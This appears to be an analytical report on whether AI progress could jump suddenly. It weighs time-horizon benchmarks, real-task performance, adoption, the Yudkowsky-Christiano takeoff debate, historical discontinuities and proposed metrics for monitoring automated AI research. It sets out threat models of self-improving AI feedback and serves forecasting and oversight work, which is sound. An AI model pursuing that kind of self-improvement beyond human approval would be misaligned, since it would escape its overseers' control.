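| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

Raising a model's reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies its time horizon by ten, and the last tenth of a percentage point makes the horizon infinite, even though the model has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of work. Ord notes that it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system could be far more capable even at computer tasks, solving harder problems with less compute. He also doubts that a rising time horizon would shorten the generation time much, because it measures how long AI can work rather than how fast.

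The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to be accelerating. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

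If a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. A percentage score can't go above 100, so it stays finite even if another measure becomes infinite. Forecasters who find that one measure is heading for infinity therefore need to check whether a broader measure is too.

The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore go through nearly four doublings in that range with little improvement in the model. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes far more progress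 than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

That could explain some of the rapid growth between March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and March 2025, when the best models reached about an hour. It doesn't explain the growth since then, because Fithian found that outside that range, a task's difficulty rises almost in line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans.

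### From benchmark to real task

Rising benchmark scores might not lead to broad automation for three reasons, each of which needs different evidence to assess. AI may do worse on real tasks than on test tasks, it may be able to do many of a job's tasks but not the whole job, or it may be able to do the whole job but not be used by many organisations.

METR found no sign of a slowdown on test tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models succeeded half the time on new, harder tasks lasting up to 27 hours, as long as the answers were checkable. On most of METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

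The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. METR usually treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour time horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

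Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take. ErnestScribbler also notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would understate how long those tasks take, which could bias the doubling time.

AI does much worse on the everyday work of AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research in November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

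The inference result is surprising. Cunningham and colleagues had suggested that AI should help a lot with inference because faster code is easy to recognise. Being able to check an answer evidently isn't enough. Production code also has to fit into a large existing system, which may be much of the difficulty.

Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He extrapolates METR time horizons from ECI scores and compares them with the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that AI could reliably do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and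 nine minutes at Google.

The size of the gap is less certain than those ratios suggest. Naam's extrapolation of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate is probably too high, because METR later measured at most 27 hours for public models at 50 per cent, an easier standard. If the true figure were five hours, its ratio to OpenAI's figure would be about 25.

A workplace may also include tasks that nobody could complete, because the request is unclear or a system is down. If 15 per cent of tasks are like this, AI must complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If 20 per cent are, even perfect AI can't exceed 80 per cent. In OpenAI's figures, something other than task length seems to cause many of the failures. Success falls from 80 per cent on tasks of about 12 minutes to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, a modest drop for tasks at least ten times as long.

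These corrections would narrow Naam's gap but not close it. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, forecasts based on time horizons will get further from real performance each month.

AI's progress on real work looks more encouraging on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators consider its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 per cent for that model at high effort and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

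How large the improvement looks also depends on the measure. AI now succeeds at more than 16 times as many projects, up from 2.5 to 41 per cent, but it still fails at 59 per cent of them. A company that wants to hand over all its freelance work will care more about the failures. If it can check each result and redo the bad ones, the increase in successes will matter more.

Either way, such a rise is strong evidence that benchmark progress carries over to real tasks, though it does so late and then sometimes very fast. But freelance projects usually come with a written brief and a defined product, so they are closer to test tasks than most office work is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

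### From task to whole job

Most jobs consist of tasks that depend on one another, so small failure rates compound. An AI that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks will get through ten in a row without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. An unreliable AI can still be very useful if a person catches its errors, but then the job is only partly automated.

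OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its published goals. In a September 2026 report on research acceleration, it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work.

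The "few days" figure is compatible with the 46 per cent success rate on much shorter tasks. An intern who sometimes completes a three-day project can also fail at half of all three-hour projects. A manager who doesn't know in advance which ones will fail has to check everything.

METR's latest tests require some of the judgement that a whole research job does. AI models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but some of the results are still poor. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

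Those are only two tests, and METR's staff may be demanding judges of work in their own field. But designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the result matters for the feedback loop as well as the wider economy. An AI with a 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks can still need a person to decide what is worth measuring.

In programming, doing tasks faster doesn't necessarily produce more finished work. In October 2026, Ars Technica reported on a study in which coding agents led to more code but not more finished software. Finished software is closer to what an employer pays for than lines of code, which measure only one task. Amdahl's law applies here too, since faster coding may only lengthen the queue for human review.

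### From ability to adoption

Surveys of firms measure whether organisations have changed what they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. If productivity means output per worker, these figures imply about 0.6 per cent fewer workers.

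The survey is good evidence that adoption had been slow, but poor evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do, because the three years it covers ended before those models existed. Executives may also miss gains that employees make on their own initiative. Executives' expectations deserve little weight as a forecast of AI progress, but they affect how much firms will invest in using AI.

Standard economic figures can also miss benefits to users, so AI can be valuable to many people while adding little to measured output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) used online experiments to measure how much money people would want in return for giving up AI chatbots. They estimated that the benefit to consumers was substantially greater than AI companies' revenue.

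Price can hold back adoption even where AI is good enough. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. An AI company may consider that worthwhile, because a better algorithm improves every model it trains. Few accountants or shop managers could justify spending that much. A benchmark score that doesn't include cost is therefore little help in judging which jobs are worth automating. However, the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly.

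Organisations also need time to change. Cunningham and colleagues expect laws and regulators to lag behind a rapid acceleration, and think faster change may bring higher adjustment costs. They compare this to the "China shock", the rapid growth of Chinese imports that some economists believe hurt American workers more because it happened quickly. Resistance to these costs could delay adoption further.

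AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than almost anyone else. They build the tools, control the compute and can change how they work without waiting for a customer. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and in September that its researchers' use of agents was growing faster than other teams' use. Even if AI were equally good at every kind of office work, AI research would probably be among the first to change.

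## What would justify forecasting a sudden jump?

A forecast of a sudden jump may be about the resources that go into AI research, what AI can do, or its effects on the world. Any one of these can jump while the other two change slowly.

### Inputs, abilities and effects

OpenAI's research inputs jumped in the first half of 2026, when the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold, but its models improved by far less. Inputs would jump even more if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while leading companies employ only thousands of people. But with Davidson and Houlden's median allowance for duplicated effort and limited experiments, a thousandfold increase in labour would make research only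 about eight times as fast.

A sudden jump in ability can also have little effect on the world. The nineteenth-century steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the ship apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and that on many measures nobody built a larger one for 40 years.

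The effects of AI can jump even if its abilities improve steadily. Suppose AI can do a task for $500 that a person does for $100. If the cost of AI falls tenfold a year, AI becomes cheaper than the person after about eight months, and many firms might then switch at once.

Outsiders may see a sudden jump where developers saw steady progress, because outsiders see only released models. If a company's best internal model improves steadily but the company releases a new one only once a year, the public sees a year's progress at once. Ord warns that self-improvement could make the steps between releases larger, leaving society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

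### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky uses the physicist Enrico Fermi's reactor to show how a small change in feedback can change how a system behaves. As Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, the neutron level rose after each pull and then settled. After a final pull of twelve inches, it kept climbing. Fermi had predicted this because he understood the physics, but someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected the level to settle again. Yudkowsky argues that AI researchers have no comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve an AI system, so smooth progress in the past gives little assurance that future progress will be smooth.

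Crossing the threshold does not by itself produce a jump. Suppose each unit of progress leads to k further units in the next round of feedback. If k is 0.99, one initial unit grows to a total of 18 after 20 rounds. If k is 1.01, the total is 22. These two cases are hard to tell apart at this stage, although they eventually diverge. If k is 1.5, the total is more than 6,600. A forecaster who expects a jump therefore needs a reason to think k will rise far above 1 within a few rounds. For example, AI might acquire the one skill that had kept people essential to research.

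Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that large gains in intelligence did not need exponentially more effort, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take evolution ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this summary extremely oversimplified. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves faster or larger brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself.

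Christiano's reply, as *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, is that evolution favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce in its current surroundings, so intelligence increases only when it happens to help. Human ancestors may have become much better at technology quite suddenly because nothing had selected for that ability before. AI developers try to make every model useful, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

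This reply assumes that developers don't overlook simple, powerful changes. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that AI researchers are poor optimisers too and sometimes miss things. Another writer, in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, thought such changes probably did exist for chimpanzees, and that the important question was whether people would fail to find the equivalent for AI.

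Recent evidence favours Christiano, though not decisively. Karpathy's agent found improvements that he had missed, but they were small. The Transformer was far more powerful, and researchers took decades to find it. Even so, much of its advantage appeared gradually as training runs grew, so it did not produce one enormous jump when it was introduced.

### The case for continuity

The economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky in late 2008, in exchanges later collected in a volume by Yudkowsky, Hanson and Sotala. In Yudkowsky's rough summary of Hanson's view, which he notes Hanson had not confirmed, the world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, any single AI would contribute very little to the economy. As AI became cheaper and did more of the work, growth would rise smoothly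 to a much higher rate, with world output doubling every one to twelve months.

The comparison with the whole economy is the weakest part of this argument. AI research takes place in a few companies, and one of them could soon have an AI workforce equivalent to millions of researchers. Such a company could speed up its own research long before it made much difference to world output.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a different argument, which is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world and produce growth almost as fast as better AI would. By the time the most capable systems arrived, the world would have changed so much that they would no longer look like a jump.

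Slightly worse versions do usually come first, but they are not always nearly as useful. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. A plane with a range of 1,500 miles was only slightly worse, but it was useless for this purpose. According to Grace, the first aeroplane flew at about the speed that the fastest liners would reach six years later. With enough range, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend in crossing speed. The first aeroplane to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

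Work may have similar thresholds, because an AI that makes one serious mistake a day may save an employer little if someone must check everything it does. Christiano's argument is strongest for tasks where partial success is valuable, such as drafting code for a programmer, and weakest for jobs that an employer can hand over only as a whole.

Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. By late 2026, output was growing nowhere near fast enough to double in four years. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, weaker AI will have changed the world much less beforehand than Christiano's 2018 argument suggests. Slow adoption could still make the takeoff count as slow under his definition,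 which measures deployment as well as AI ability.

This dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### How often have technologies jumped?

The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in past technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to stand out.

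| What AI Impacts counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends examined, in about 21 areas | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of ten years or more | 20 (53%) |
| Trends with at least one large, robust jump | 12 (32%) |
| Events that caused large, robust jumps | 10 |
| Average rate of large, robust jumps | About 0.1% per trend per year |
| Average share of a trend's total progress that came from them | 14% |

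The ten events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and a new family of superconductors. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper bound for technologies in general. A bigger problem with applying them to AI is that software may not have room for a 100-year jump. Davidson and Houlden think it could improve by at most 6 to 16 years' worth of recent progress before it reaches its limits. Ten years' worth of AI progress in one year would arrive only nine years early, so it would not count as even a moderate jump. A low rate of 100-year jumps is therefore almost no evidence against a takeoff that most people would find shockingly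 sudden.

Whether progress counts as a discontinuity also depends on the curve that forecasters expect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. In the standard equation, feedback with an r above 1 also produces a hyperbola. A forecaster who left out the feedback would call the result a discontinuity, even though it might match a forecast that included it.

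Changes in growth rates are a better guide to a feedback process. Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than a return to the old trend.

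Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A jump on one benchmark is therefore more likely than a jump in the overall value of AI.

### Did mathematical ability jump in 2026?

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. By AI Impacts' method, with the average rate since 1992 as the trend, this progress came more than 30 years early.

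A steady rise in ability could produce the same result. A list of famous open problems leaves out everything people have already solved, so nearly all the problems on it are at least slightly beyond human ability. AI can therefore improve for years without solving any of them.

Suppose the difficulty of the 100 problems ranges evenly from 100 to 130 on some scale, and AI's ability rises ten points every six months. AI solves none of the problems during the year and a half it takes to go from 70 to 100. In the next six months, the number solved jumps from zero to 33, although ability has grown at the same rate throughout.

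Other measures support this explanation. FrontierMath includes problems of varying difficulty whose answers are already known, so it can show progress before AI reaches the limits of human ability. AI's score on it had passed 32 per cent by the end of 2025, before the surge began. METR's time horizons, which were doubling every 3.6 months, would have roughly tripled in the six months that djbinder counted. That growth is very fast, but much smoother than the growth in the number of solved problems.

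A single new trick could also have caused the surge, for example if AI had become unusually good at finding counterexamples. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. A jump in effort is harder to rule out. If AI companies began using far more compute on famous problems in mid-2026, the count would have risen even if their models had stayed the same.

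The most likely explanation is that rapidly improving models, probably helped by extra effort, crossed a threshold where many problems lay close together. This is a warning for forecasters who expect smooth progress to have smooth effects. Grace gives an example of a sudden effect that people could have predicted. A ballistic missile must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aircraft in the 1950s. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have forecast a jump in the speed record for delivering weapons across the ocean.

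The equivalent for automation would be to find out how close together the thresholds for different jobs are. Many jobs may become worth automating at about the same time if they all depend on one missing ability, such as learning from a few weeks of experience. The thresholds will be more spread out if each job needs its own data, equipment and legal approval. Mathematics has few of these obstacles, and Chan, Winter and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman there long before it does in general.

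### What sudden broad automation would require

The most common account of a sudden move to broad automation starts with a software intelligence explosion and depends on six assumptions:

- **Feedback above the threshold.** AI research must meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1.
- **A wide range.** The feedback must stay above the threshold for long enough. In Davidson and Houlden's units, ten years' worth of progress takes 80 doublings of software.
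- **Short generation times.** Companies must be able to train and start using each improved model within weeks or a few months.
- **No binding bottleneck.** Research must not run short of chips, data or human judgement before AI becomes broadly capable.
- **Transfer to broad work.** Gains in AI research must carry over to work where results are harder to check.
- **Fast deployment.** Organisations must be willing, able and legally allowed to use the new systems quickly.

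The last assumption could fail even if all the others held. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

### Why multiplying the probabilities can mislead

If a forecaster gives each of the six assumptions a 60 per cent chance, the chance that all six hold is 4.7 per cent only if the assumptions are independent. These assumptions have causes in common, so the 4.7 per cent figure doesn't justify dismissing the whole idea. If AI learned to get much more out of small experiments, for example, the feedback would be stronger, it would probably last longer, and a shortage of chips would matter less.

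An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is a problem AI handles well. Each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of holding if it is, and 30 per cent if it isn't. Each assumption still has a 60 per cent chance overall.

| How the six assumptions are related | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% |
| One shared cause, as in the example | 27% |
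| They all hold or all fail together | 60% |

The answer also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the argument. Splitting each assumption into two, and giving each half 60 per cent, reduces the product to 0.2 per cent although nothing about the world has changed. Two of the six assumptions already overlap, since a chip shortage is one of the main reasons the feedback might not last. A better method is to estimate each probability given that the earlier assumptions hold. A forecaster who assumes the feedback lasts for 80 doublings might then put the chance of avoiding a bottleneck at 90 per cent.

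Multiplication also leaves out other routes to the same result. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, most of the extra progress comes from the initial jump in research labour, so AI could make several years of progress in one year without a lasting explosion. Revenue could pay for enough chips to sustain a feedback loop that software alone could not. Ordinary progress could also reach the thresholds for many jobs at about the same time, as it seems to have done for famous maths problems.

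Suppose these three routes have chances of 10, 15 and 20 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one leads to sudden automation is 39 per cent. If the less likely routes succeed only when the most likely one does, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Shared causes therefore lower the chance that at least one of several arguments is right, although they raise the chance that every step in a single argument holds.

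The dispute about evolution contains an example of the second calculation. The commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* thought that either of two answers would show that Yudkowsky was right. The post had given those answers probabilities of 50 and 70 per cent, which the commenter combined to get about 85 per cent. That is correct if the answers are independent. If they aren't, the combined probability could be anywhere from 70 to 100 per cent.

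### Which measurements would help?

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also want to know how agents, people, and a mix of the two compare on real training problems when a company spends the same amount on each.

The spending figures could be a direct test of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the response of research effort to AI capability is:

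γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

γ (gamma) measures how far a more capable AI can make up for having fewer copies. Existing estimates imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 when the ECI is the measure of capability. If γ is 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold of about 15 per cent per ECI point. If γ is 0.15, they would fall just short even if they spent the whole budget on running AI.

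This conflicts with the estimate from staff surveys, in which each point adds about 9 per cent. That figure would require companies to be spending between 29 and 58 per cent of their research budgets on running AI already, but Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low. Either staff overestimate how much AI helps them or the estimates of γ are too low. The γ estimates could quite possibly be too low, because they are old and combine two studies of different tasks. Figures for actual spending would show how large the conflict is.

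Other signs of automation are easier to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and what share of its research spending goes to compute rather than people. The paper also suggests listing the actions AI may take without human approval and recording AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to begin a training run.

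No single metric is enough to show automation. Spending on compute could rise because chips became more expensive, and headcount could fall because a company ran short of money. If both happened while the company's researchers stopped writing code and spent most of their time reviewing AI's work, automation would be the more likely explanation. The metrics can change very quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. As with the count of solved problems, the rise could reflect steadily improving models crossing a threshold.

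Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would show whether rounds of improvement were still getting shorter. Growth rates don't show this. A company that doubles a model's performance every three months has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every six months, but it goes through the feedback loop twice as often.

The table matches possible observations to the six assumptions.

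| Assumption | Would make a sudden move more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback above the threshold | Each ECI point adds well over 15% to research effort | The gain stays near 9% or falls |
| A wide range | The gain per point holds up over several generations of models | Progress comes in spurts that level off |
| Short generation times | Pretraining a better model takes weeks instead of months | Training times stop falling |
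| No binding bottleneck | Algorithms keep improving quickly when compute for experiments is fixed | Algorithms improve only as fast as that compute grows |
| Transfer to broad work | Success at ordinary office work rises as fast as success on checkable tests | The gap between them widens |
| Fast deployment | Firms hand over whole jobs within months of a new model's release | Firms use new models only to assist staff |

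None of these observations would be conclusive alone, because the feedback could strengthen or weaken later. A result that changed several rows at once would be the most informative. For example, if a company held its compute for experiments fixed for a year and its algorithms still improved faster each quarter, the first and fourth assumptions would look much stronger.

Companies have begun to publish some of this information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI report several such metrics but have not proposed levels that would trigger limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't propose a clear limit either. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

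The figures would also have to appear quickly. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 12 weeks after starting work there. At the recent rate of growth, time horizons would have increased by about 70 per cent in that time. An annual report could miss an entire takeoff that lasted a few months, so companies would need to report at least every quarter, and again whenever they began using a much better model for their own research.
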